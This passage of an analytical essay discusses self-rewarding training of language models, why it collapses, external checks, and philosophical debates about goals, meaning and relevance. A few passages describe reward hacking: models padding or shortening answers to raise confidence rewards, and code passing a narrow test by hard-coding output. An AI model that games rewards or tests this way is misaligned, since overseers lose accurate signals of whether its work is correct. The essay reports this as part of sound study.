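On the mathematics problems, training produced scores within about a point of those from picking the most confident solution, even where picking lowered the score. The model seems to have learned to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have needed ten attempts to find. It therefore needs much less computation to answer, but this isn't evidence of new knowledge. Phi-2, however, improved more than selection alone would explain.

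Rewarding confidence had mixed effects on calibration, though it might be expected to make models overconfident. Phi-2's calibration error, the typical difference between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 25.1 to 19.6 percentage points, while Gemma's rose very slightly in mathematics. Van Niekerk and colleagues did not compare their method with training on true answers, but it gave better accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems than using a strong reward model trained on preference data.

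### Rewarding the majority

Another approach rewards agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model makes three independent attempts, each with a probability p of being right. The majority is right if two or three attempts are right:

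P(majority right) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. If p is 0.4, the probability is 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352. The same rule therefore makes a fairly reliable model more reliable and an unreliable one less reliable. If training then made single attempts as accurate as the majority had been, three rounds of this would raise the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.65, 0.72 and then 0.80. Starting from 0.4, it would fall to 0.35, 0.28 and then 0.20.

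When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most probable, even if its probability is below one half. If the right answer is 23:10, a model that gives it a probability of 0.4 and three other times 0.2 each will usually reward itself for 23:10, given enough attempts.

This explains how the most-common-answer reward could match a reward based on the true answers in the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B. The two rewards are identical on problems where the model's most common answer is right. They differ only where that answer is wrong, and there the most-common-answer reward reinforces the mistake.

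### Training on labels the model made up

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label a whole set of examples and then trained the models on those labels. Each example was a claim to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B". The method looks for labels that fit together:

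score = α × Σ ln P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where P is the probability that the model gives to a label after reading the other labelled examples, and α sets how much this counts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If it gives each only 0.6, the sum is −2.04, so the first set of labels fits better.

Marking every claim true could also make the labels easy to predict. The second term discourages this by penalizing pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck where no single change would raise the score.

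| Accuracy in % of Llama 3 models after training | Outside labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1 (true labels) | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 (true labels) | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (labels from people) | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 (true labels) | 79.7 |

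Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good and repeated the experiment with copies of the data without the true labels. They also made sets of labels with as many errors as the model's own, but placed at random. Models did worse with these. A model's own mistakes apparently fit its understanding of the task, so they do less harm as training examples.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and they trained a reward model on the labels. The resulting assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with the company's human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. A reward model from Anthropic's regular production scored the assistants, so the comparison did not rely on the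 new assistant's own judgement.

The method failed on a task that the researchers designed to defeat it. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, so the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and its labels led to results no better than guessing. The model had learned from its training text what people generally mean by "correct" or "helpful", but it had no way to know what this reader liked.

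Self-training seems to have the same limit for relevance. It may help a model apply a shared idea of a good answer more consistently, but the model can't learn from it that the person asking about the last train is a track worker who needs to know when the line will be empty. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to say what a model should aim for and check that it had understood them.

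### Why the gains run out

These experiments don't show what happens if training on such rewards continues. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by comparing five rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other problems from American competitions.

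At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as the true answers. As training continued, the model's answers became more consistent with each other, but its accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied four training settings and found that performance eventually declined under nearly all combinations. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and the majority reward, neither of which led to collapse during a single pass through the problems. This may be why shorter experiments look more encouraging.

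He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, which means that training concentrates a model's probability on whatever it already preferred. For the majority reward, if the most common answer has probability p, the most that one round of training can raise it to is

new p = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p), with k = e^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous version. Recall the model that gave the wrong time, 23:40, a probability of 0.5 and the right time, 23:10, a probability of 0.3. With β = 1, k is 2.72, and three full rounds raise 23:40 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The probability of 23:10 shrinks to 0.03. Before training, the model would at least have given the right time now and then, and its disagreement with itself would have been a warning. Training removes both.

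Real training steps are smaller, but the direction is the same. On each of four test problems, the most common answer initially made up 7% to 15% of the model's attempts. The same answer stayed the most common throughout, and after 50 steps it made up more than 98% of attempts.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

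One reward based on a model's own confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, while two tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.64. Models trained on this reward became extremely brief. Rewards that average certainty over the tokens led to longer answers, because a model can raise the average by adding repeated text that is easy to predict. In both cases the model learned to increase its reward, but a higher reward no longer meant that an answer was more likely to be correct.

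How long a model can train on its own judgement before collapsing depends on what it had learned beforehand. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. OLMo-2 7B collapsed after 34 steps, and training on true answers raised its score on one competition by 0.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures were 383 steps and 17.1 points. Sharpening helps for longer if a model is already more confident when it is right.

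The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when it was trained on only 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. When they trained it on 32 problems for which nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, its scores on other competition problems still rose somewhat. The model can't have learned correct mathematics from those rewards. More likely, the training made it give its preferred answers more consistently in general, which helped on problems where those answers were right.

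So a model can improve for a while on a reward that contains no information about the truth, as long as its preferences were mostly right to begin with. This suggests that a system's judgement can be useful even if the system has no goal of its own. But not every internal check is enough, because when the check is computed from the preferences that produced the answers, more training makes the model more confident in its mistakes.

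### What an external check adds

He and colleagues propose rewards that don't depend on how sure the model is. They tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3 and 5 can reach 16 with (3 + 5) × 2. Checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic, though finding one can be hard.

Two small Qwen models proposed solutions and then judged them by following written instructions, such as checking that each number appears exactly once. They became more accurate than models rewarded for certainty. Around step 200, the verdicts got worse as the model in training found wrong solutions that passed its own checks. The verdicts later recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

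He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model did the checking itself. Someone had written the rules for checking into the prompt, so the standard came from outside the model. The model also had to be able to follow them. The smaller model succeeded with only one of two versions of the instructions, while a version already tuned to follow instructions succeeded with both. This is a single experiment on one kind of puzzle, so it is only preliminary evidence that such checks avoid the collapse.

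A program can do the checking more reliably. A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows logically from earlier ones. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The model's confidence affects neither check, so a sound proof checker rejects a false step even when the model is certain of it. That rejection gives the training process information that the model's own probabilities lacked. Like the station software, the checker needs no goal or stake of its own.

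These programs have limits too. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought of. If the only test checks that the program gives "23:10" for the last train from the central station, a program that prints "23:10" for every station will pass, and training will reward it. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what the person wanted to know.

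## Can there be a right answer for a system with no goal of its own?

A proof checker can reject a false step only because rules define which steps are valid. Richard Sutton doubts that any comparable standard applies to a language model's replies. If he is right, better internal checks wouldn't help, because there would be no standard to check the replies against.

### Sutton's argument

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued roughly as follows:

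1. A system that learns while it is in use needs some way to tell, during that use, whether it did the right thing.
2. A goal determines what the right thing is. In reinforcement learning, it is whatever brings reward.
3. A language model has no goal. Predicting the next token doesn't count, because it doesn't change the world.
4. So there is no right thing for the model to say, and no ground truth, meaning no fact to compare its replies with.
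5. So the model can't learn from its conversations. It doesn't even start out with knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and here there is no truth to have beliefs about.

Sutton used chess to explain how a goal guides learning. In temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent, a program keeps an estimate of how likely it is to win. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.58 when the program captures a bishop. The method treats the difference,

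new estimate − old estimate = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08,

as an immediate reward for the moves that led to the capture. If the program were playing to lose, the same capture might lower its estimate of success to 0.42, and the method would discourage those moves. So the goal determines whether the capture was a good move. It doesn't determine whether the capture was legal or which pieces are left on the board.

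Sutton himself draws a similar distinction. He said an agent learns the consequences of its actions by acting and seeing what happens, not from reward. He called predicting what will happen an even simpler case of having a ground truth. So by his account, a prediction can be right or wrong whatever the agent's goal is.

A reply about the last train is both an action and a statement. Step 2 is plausible for the action but not for the statement. Sutton's argument therefore works better for relevance than for correctness, as does premise 2 of the argument against self-assessment.

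### Is predicting the next token a goal?

Sutton said that language models have no goals. Patel answered that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence those tokens, and Patel agreed that next-token prediction isn't a goal about the external world.

But a task can have right answers even if doing it changes nothing. Weather forecasts are right or wrong, though forecasters don't influence the weather. In pre-training, each prediction can also be compared with the actual next token in the text. Sutton answered that this token shows the model what it should say, not what the world will do in response. Once the model is in use, the token it produces is an action, and there is no text to compare it with.

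Sutton is right that a model in use no longer has a text to check its output against, and matching the text was a poor standard for truth anyway, since the text can be wrong. But his reason for denying that the model has a goal, that its tokens have no effects, also no longer holds. The tokens become part of the text the model continues from, and the passenger acts on them. Step 3 therefore describes pre-training better than it describes a chatbot, especially one that developers have also trained with rewards.

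Sutton granted that a model can be given the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics is different because it is a matter of computation, like planning with known rules, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. This difference affects how a system can find the right answer, but there is a right answer in both cases. The time of the last train, for example, is as definite as the answer to a sum, even though nobody can derive it from axioms.

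Patel also pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply, and that it sometimes abandons a failing approach halfway through a problem. Sutton was not persuaded. He said a model may answer when asked for such a prediction, but it won't be surprised by what the user does. By surprise he meant a change in the system, such as learning, caused by an unexpected event.

### No right answer, or no feedback?

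Sutton's argument conflates the claim that nothing makes a reply right with the claim that a model in use gets no feedback on whether its reply was right. Suppose the chatbot says the train leaves at 23:40, and the passenger arrives at 23:30 to find that it left at 23:10. If the passenger never mentions this to the chatbot, it gets no feedback, but its answer was still wrong. Lack of feedback seriously hinders learning, but there are still facts for the model to learn.

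In 2026, Sutton emphasized learning more. He had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two explained their views in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton's main complaint was that a language model's weights never change while it talks to people. He said that all learning is continual, so a system with frozen weights doesn't learn at all.

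He also asked what keeps a system's knowledge correct. For language models, he answered that people did a lot of training after pre-training, made sure the knowledge was correct, and then froze it. He seems to accept that the knowledge can be correct, but he objects that people maintain it instead of the system, and that they stop once it is frozen.

Javed's position was more qualified. He said more context changes a model's state and so its next prediction, though he doesn't count this as a substitute for changing the weights. He also named two exceptions to the rule about frozen weights, the coding company Cursor's Tab and Composer models. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and updates a model for all of them at once, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

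A model with fixed weights can still judge an answer. Gemma rejected some of its own wrong answers without its weights changing, and a person who could no longer form lasting memories could still spot a mistake in a sum. But what the model has stored can go out of date, as happened with the model that learned the old timetable.

Sutton and Javed expect this problem to be general because the world is far more complex than any system in it, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. The problem also affects relevance. In the interview with Patel, Sutton observed that people in a job learn what the particular people they work with like, rather than what people like on average. Suppose a track worker asks a chatbot about the last train every night. If it keeps no record of their conversations, it will treat him as a passenger each time. He could solve that by telling it what he needs, which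 would give it information but not a goal of its own.

### From a goal to its own goal

Even if Sutton is right that judging a reply requires a goal, the goal claim also requires that the goal be the system's own, and he doesn't argue that. He told Patel that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. He would like to add a reward for coming to understand one's environment, but he doesn't make it a condition for there being a right answer.

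Sutton also endorsed a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. As Sutton gave it, intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The definition doesn't specify whose goals, so a program that is good at achieving its owner's goals satisfies it just as well as an animal that is good at finding food.

Suppose an examiner is marking a geography paper with the exam board's scheme, which she did not write. The scheme gives a mark for naming a river and nothing for describing it, which she thinks is silly. She can still mark correctly by the board's standard, and she can notice when she has given a script the wrong mark.

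The examiner probably wouldn't apply the scheme without some goal of her own, such as keeping her job or being fair to the candidates. A defender of the goal claim can point this out, but that goal doesn't determine which marks are right. If one examiner works for the money and another loves geography, the same marks are right for both as long as they use the same scheme. If the board changes the scheme, the right marks change even though neither examiner's goals have.

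The reply also risks a regress. If the examiner needs a goal of her own, such as fairness, to apply the board's standard, we can ask what makes her apply her standard of fairness. If the answer is a further goal, the same question arises about that goal. If at some point she is simply disposed to apply a standard, then training might give a machine such a disposition too.

Her own goals could matter more when a candidate gives a good answer that the board didn't think of. An examiner who cares about fairness might query the scheme, while an indifferent one would mark the answer wrong. But to see that the answer is good, she has to know some geography and what the question was meant to test. Caring makes her more likely to use this knowledge but doesn't provide it. This suggests a weaker and more plausible version of the goal claim, that a system without goals of its own could judge its outputs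 but often wouldn't.

### Standards from a history of selection

A thing can also fail without wanting anything. A heart, for example, fails when it stops pumping. Philosophers often explain this by saying that evolution preserved hearts because they pumped, and that this history makes pumping their function. That function is then the standard for judging whether a heart is good or bad.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this idea to language models and ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. A state that represents something must be capable of misrepresenting it, so carrying information isn't enough. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire.

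They explain how this is possible in terms of functions. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of responding to edges, because evolution selected them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. A neuron can have this function even if it often fails to perform it. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

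The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. An internal state must be connected to something in the world in a way that lets the state carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models get the information indirectly, from text by people who have dealt with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people know about enriched uranium. Few people have been near it, but most can think and talk about it because they have learned about it from others.

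Their case for the function depends mainly on the tuning that follows pre-training. In pre-training, a model fails only by not matching the text, but in tuning, raters rank its replies partly by whether they are true, so the reward depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a later summary that internal states which help a model give true answers persist through tuning because of the information they carry. Suppose tuning preserved some of a chatbot's internal states because they carried information about departure times. If those states now lead it to answer "23:40" when the train leaves at 23:10, they have failed to do what training selected them for.

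They argue more tentatively that text prediction may be enough in narrow domains. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move. In the 2023 version, they also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard. If a user gives a model several colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code for cyan, the model has a task it can fail.

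If this account is right, a model's reply can be wrong even if no one reads it, and the model doesn't need to have chosen the standard or want to meet it. The standard still comes from outside the model, since people designed the tuning, but edge-detecting neurons didn't choose their standards either. The same reasoning seems to extend to relevance, because raters also reward replies for being helpful, so a history of the railway would be a failure even if it were entirely true.

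A difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all rely on an old timetable, tuning will favour states that lead the model to answer with the outdated time, "23:40". One could describe the function of these states as giving the real departure time, which they fail to do, or as matching what raters believe, which they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that developers tell raters to reward truthfulness. But then the standard comes partly from the developers' intentions, not just from which states the tuning preserved.

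Other critics doubt that the account explains enough. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the summary, objected that people also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. This is a problem if the account is supposed to explain understanding, but it seems acceptable if the account explains only how a state can be in error, since a thermostat can also register the wrong temperature. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the connection between a representation and what it stands for is the right one to ask about, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

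### Do the outputs mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a more radical claim than Sutton's. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's answer of "23:40" can't be false, because it has no literal meaning.

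In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example of how intentions fix meaning, a woman called Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window. She mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, what she meant by "bat" depends on her intention, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently.

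The intentions they require are modest. Sita doesn't have to be able to describe hers. It is enough that she has separate concepts for the animal and the piece of equipment, and that one of them explains why she spoke. They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even this:

- Tokens often don't coincide with units of meaning, and "bat" is converted into the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
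- The same type of network can process images or proteins, and nothing tells it that its numbers stand for language.
- Training aims at predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.
- Software selects tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce inconsistent answers.

The point about "bat" applies only to the start of the process. A model's later layers combine each token with the text before it, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about cricket and one about caves. The randomness isn't essential either, since Gemma answered the trivia questions by greedy selection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any set of numbers has infinitely many possible interpretations. But this is also true of the activity of neurons, so something has to narrow down the interpretations in people too. Coelho Mollo and Millière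 would say that causal connections and a history of selection narrow them down in both people and models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a reply from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), who argue that a speaker can borrow the meaning of a word from a community. Someone who knows of Peano only from an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, is still talking about Peano when she repeats that false claim, though she knows nothing true about him. A model trained on a community's text might refer to Peano in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they think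 it would have to be very slight and see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose that a word used by a system refers to whatever was the main cause of the information associated with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. If a famous boxer caused most of the training text that contains the name, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would, on this proposal, be referring to the boxer.

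Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare language models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy has meaning only because it preserves what an author meant, whereas a model produces new text. They also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the training text had the same statistics, the model would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so its outputs don't respond to meaning. This is a good objection to the claim that models are sensitive to meaning, but it is less effective against the view that meaning comes from history, because the same string can mean different things in different communities, as "Gift" means poison in a German newspaper but not in an English one.

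The dispute over whether a model's outputs have meaning of their own matters less for correctness than it seems to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from the outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them. They call what people read into the text "ersatz meaning". If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and its answer mentions a bat, readers take the word to mean the animal, because only then would the answer be relevant. In the same way, a passenger reads "23:40" as a departure time, and the claim she reads into it is false. Researchers who compare outputs with an answer key also read them this way, so their measurements of accuracy don't depend on whether the outputs have meaning of their own.

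### Being wrong and being able to tell

Whether an output can be wrong is a separate question from whether the system can tell. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer only the former. They say explicitly that they don't claim models know what they mean or have any conception of truth or falsity. A printed timetable shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Can its output be wrong? | Can it detect the error? |
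|---|---|---|
| Printed timetable | yes | no |
| Station software that compares drafts with the timetable | yes | yes, unless the timetable is wrong |
| Gemma answering trivia questions | yes, at least as people read its answers | sometimes |
| Examiner with a marking scheme | yes | usually |

An account of what makes outputs wrong therefore can't show that a model has an evaluative mechanism. A history of rewards for true answers could give a model the function of telling the truth without giving it a way to detect its failures. Conversely, a signal could help sort right answers from wrong ones even if the outputs had only ersatz meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that such a model is sorting strings of characters, not judging statements, but the sorting would be just as useful to the passenger.

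The idea of selected functions can also apply to the checking signal. Nobody knows what, if anything, training selected Gemma's confidence signal to do. If training preserved it because it indicated which answers raters would accept, then high confidence in a popular misconception isn't a malfunction. The case is clearer when developers reward a model for admitting uncertainty on questions it would get wrong, as in the experiment that taught Qwen3-8B to abstain. That reward favours internal states that carry information about the model's likely errors. If training preserved those states for that reason, detecting errors is part of their function, so when the model is confident in a wrong answer, the check has failed as well as the answer.

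## Does judging relevance require something at stake?

Station software can check a draft reply against the timetable because someone has already decided that the timetable is what matters. Without such a decision, a machine has to work out which of the things it knows are relevant to its task. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. If judging relevance requires having something at stake, only a being that can fare well or badly can solve it.

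### Three robots and a bomb

When John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, they meant a narrower problem about describing actions in formal logic. If a program is given only the rule that opening a door makes the door open, it can't infer that the walls keep their colour, so somebody has to state that separately. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, this could take up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about things that stay the same. Logicians have since found more compact ways to state what an action leaves unchanged.

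Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which Dennett illustrated in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it fails to infer that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

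The third robot fails because checking every fact for relevance takes nearly as long as considering every fact. At a thousandth of a second per check, a robot that knows a million facts needs almost 17 minutes. A person making a midnight sandwich also relies on a huge number of facts, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, without going through them. Dennett therefore thinks the frame problem applies to everyone, not just AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes a similar question from Jerry Fodor about how a program determines which beliefs a robot should reconsider once it has started to act.

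In Dennett's story, the first robot had something to lose. Its only task was to fend for itself, and the battery was its energy supply. That gave it a reason to fetch the battery but didn't help it see that the bomb would come too. A defender of the stake claim can say that nothing really mattered to the robot because its designers had given it the task, but must then explain how something mattering to the robot would have led it to infer that the bomb would come too.

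### Computers that don't care

Hubert Dreyfus was already criticising AI on related grounds before Dennett's story. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people's bodies, needs and skills make some things stand out from the beginning, so they don't search a neutral list of facts for the relevant ones. Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus also blamed the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. A practised cook, for example, reaches for the knife without first retrieving the fact that knives cut.

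In a 1979 essay, John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that a being must care who it is to care about guilt, self-respect or death, or to really understand a story about them.

Caring could determine what counts as relevant, which is plausible because relevance depends on a purpose. It could also help a person find the relevant facts in time, but caring about the result isn't enough for this. A traveller may care a lot about catching the last train and still forget that the clocks went forward that morning. Dreyfus's point about skill is a more promising explanation of how people find relevant facts, because skill directs attention. But people acquire skill through practice, and a system with nothing at stake might acquire it that way too.

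### From self-production to relevance

Jaeger and colleagues develop the idea of caring into a biological theory. They start from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as a game of chess, where the possible states and moves are defined in advance, and large worlds, where they aren't. A passenger stranded at midnight is in a large world. He could take a bus, ring a friend or sleep in the waiting room, and nobody could list everything that might matter.

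Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms live in large worlds and face ill-defined problems, while algorithms operate in small worlds with categories that somebody supplied. An organism first has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem by picking out what matters, which they call relevance realization. They distinguish this from Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, which is only about communication.

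They explain this ability by the way living things produce themselves. A cell's enzymes help build its other parts, which help make and maintain the enzymes. If this process stops, the cell dies. The cell therefore has at least one goal that nobody assigned, to keep itself going. Relative to that goal, sugar in its surroundings is good and poison is bad.

The cell also has to anticipate. A bacterium that swims towards more concentrated sugar acts on a kind of expectation without being aware of it. It inherited this expectation because the same behaviour helped its ancestors survive. In Jaeger and colleagues' account, an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. For example, someone who climbs a wall to look for a bus stop may see a taxi rank and change her plan.

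They conclude that no algorithm can capture this process completely. The features that might matter can't be listed beforehand, and relevant features have no property in common. Treating the search for relevant features as another problem leads to an infinite regress, because solving that problem also requires deciding what is relevant to it.

### From "arises in living things" to "cannot be computed"

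The bacterium makes the contrast with machines less clear. Jaeger and colleagues grant that its responses are inflexible and that it can't learn as animals do. Its sensitivity to sugar comes from selection over many generations. If that sensitivity counts as relevance realization, it isn't obvious why a response that a network acquired through training shouldn't count too. Unlike the network, the bacterium produces itself. But this difference could explain why sugar matters to the bacterium without showing that only self-producing things can pick out what matters.

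The claim that algorithms exist in a small world is true in the sense that a language model has a fixed vocabulary and a fixed set of operations. But a fixed set of symbols can describe situations that nobody foresaw, just as 26 letters are enough for any English novel. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a program with several frames and rules for choosing between them just has a larger frame. This is a good objection to a program whose designers wrote all its frames by hand, but it has less force against a network that learned its categories from data, because nobody listed those categories in advance. Jaeger and colleagues maintain that people still supply such a network's framing indirectly, though one could say that evolution supplies an organism's framing too.

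The regress would also apply to organisms if they had to choose every frame by reasoning about it. They avoid it because at some level they simply respond, as when a sugar molecule binds to a receptor. A network's weights also determine its response without prior reasoning about what is relevant. So the regress is a problem for Dennett's third robot, but not for every possible machine. The lack of a property common to all relevant things doesn't rule machines out either. A network can learn to recognise handwritten sevens from examples, even though they needn't share any one stroke.

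The most doubtful step is from the biology to the claim about computation. Jaeger and colleagues draw on Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who argued that algorithmic models can't fully describe a system whose parts produce one another in a circle. In a footnote, they accept that Mossio and colleagues (2009) showed how to simulate such systems on a computer. They answer that a cell's parts have to build one another physically, whereas a simulation only calculates, so computability isn't the issue.

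Even if this is right and a simulated cell isn't alive, a simulated judgement may still be a judgement. A simulated calculator gives real answers, although simulated digestion doesn't feed anyone. Judging relevance for somebody else seems more like calculation than digestion, since the passenger needs the departure time, and a program that reliably picks it out gives her what a clerk would.

Jaeger and colleagues also compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic contains true statements that can't be proved within it. This is only an analogy, since the theorem isn't about cells or relevance.

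Even if Jaeger and colleagues' argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a machine must have something at stake to tell a relevant reply from an irrelevant one. Algorithms could fail to capture a process completely and still capture it well enough for most purposes, as weather models do with the atmosphere. Jaeger and colleagues themselves accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization to some extent.

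An online reviewer of Jaeger and colleagues' paper objects that they assume a narrow idea of computation, based on Turing machines and ordinary computer hardware. The reviewer instead proposes that life is a form of hypercomputation, or computation beyond what any Turing machine can do. But existing computers aren't hypercomputers, so the reviewer in effect concedes the paper's point about them.

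Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) made an earlier version of the argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argued that nobody can list in advance everything an object could be used for, so algorithms can't discover new uses as organisms do. A contributor to a LessWrong forum discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, disputed a related claim that machines don't act from an internal history. The contributor pointed out that language models have both their trained weights and the text in their context window.

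Some agents on the simulated island found a way of throwing blocks that the researchers hadn't known was possible, which is also some evidence against the argument about new uses. Jaeger and colleagues could correctly reply that a simulator is still a small world, since its program determines everything that can happen in it, but neither the agents nor the researchers had a list of uses. Jaeger still defends the difference between organisms and machines in *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a July 2026 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast.

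### Errors that a system can detect for itself

Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, argues that a representation must be able to be wrong in a way that the system itself can detect, because otherwise the system couldn't learn from its errors. A history of selection doesn't provide this. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, selection can make a state wrong even if the system has no way of finding out.

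This seems to require comparing a representation with the world, which a system can access only through its own states. Bickhard avoids the difficulty by treating representations as anticipations of what will happen if the system acts. Suppose a frog sees a small dark object and prepares to catch and swallow it. If it turns out to be a pebble, the frog doesn't get the result its action was set up to produce. The frog can detect that failure in its own activity, without comparing an inner picture of a fly with the object.

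Machines can meet this part of the requirement in some situations. A coding agent that expects a program to pass a test can run the test and find that the program fails. A chatbot that has given the wrong departure time can't detect the mistake this way unless the passenger writes back or the chatbot can look up the timetable. Gemma's confidence signal, by contrast, can indicate that an answer may be wrong before any consequences arrive.

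Bickhard also tries to explain why the failure is an error from the frog's point of view and not just a difference between two states. He argues that living things must act to stay in existence. A candle flame helps to maintain itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but it can't do anything different when the wax runs out, whereas a bacterium changes direction when conditions get worse. Gregoromichelaki (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, cites Bickhard to support a similar view, that standards emerge from biological and social processes.

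A system can meet one part of Bickhard's account without meeting the other. A coding agent may revise a program after a failed test even though the failure does the agent no harm. Bickhard could say that the agent has detected a mismatch without detecting an error of its own. But the agent can use the mismatch to find and correct the mistake, so his stronger requirement seems to be more about whose error it is than about whether the system can find it.

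### Relevance as the weight given to errors

Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, also helped develop an account that is easier to turn into a mechanism. In 2022, he worked with Brett Andersen and Mark Miller to connect relevance realization with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. In a recorded talk, *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, he presents the two frameworks as converging on a solution to the frame problem.

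The central idea is precision, which is how reliable the brain expects a signal to be. In a simple statistical version, precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the best combination of two independent signals is

estimate = (π₁x₁ + π₂x₂) / (π₁ + π₂),

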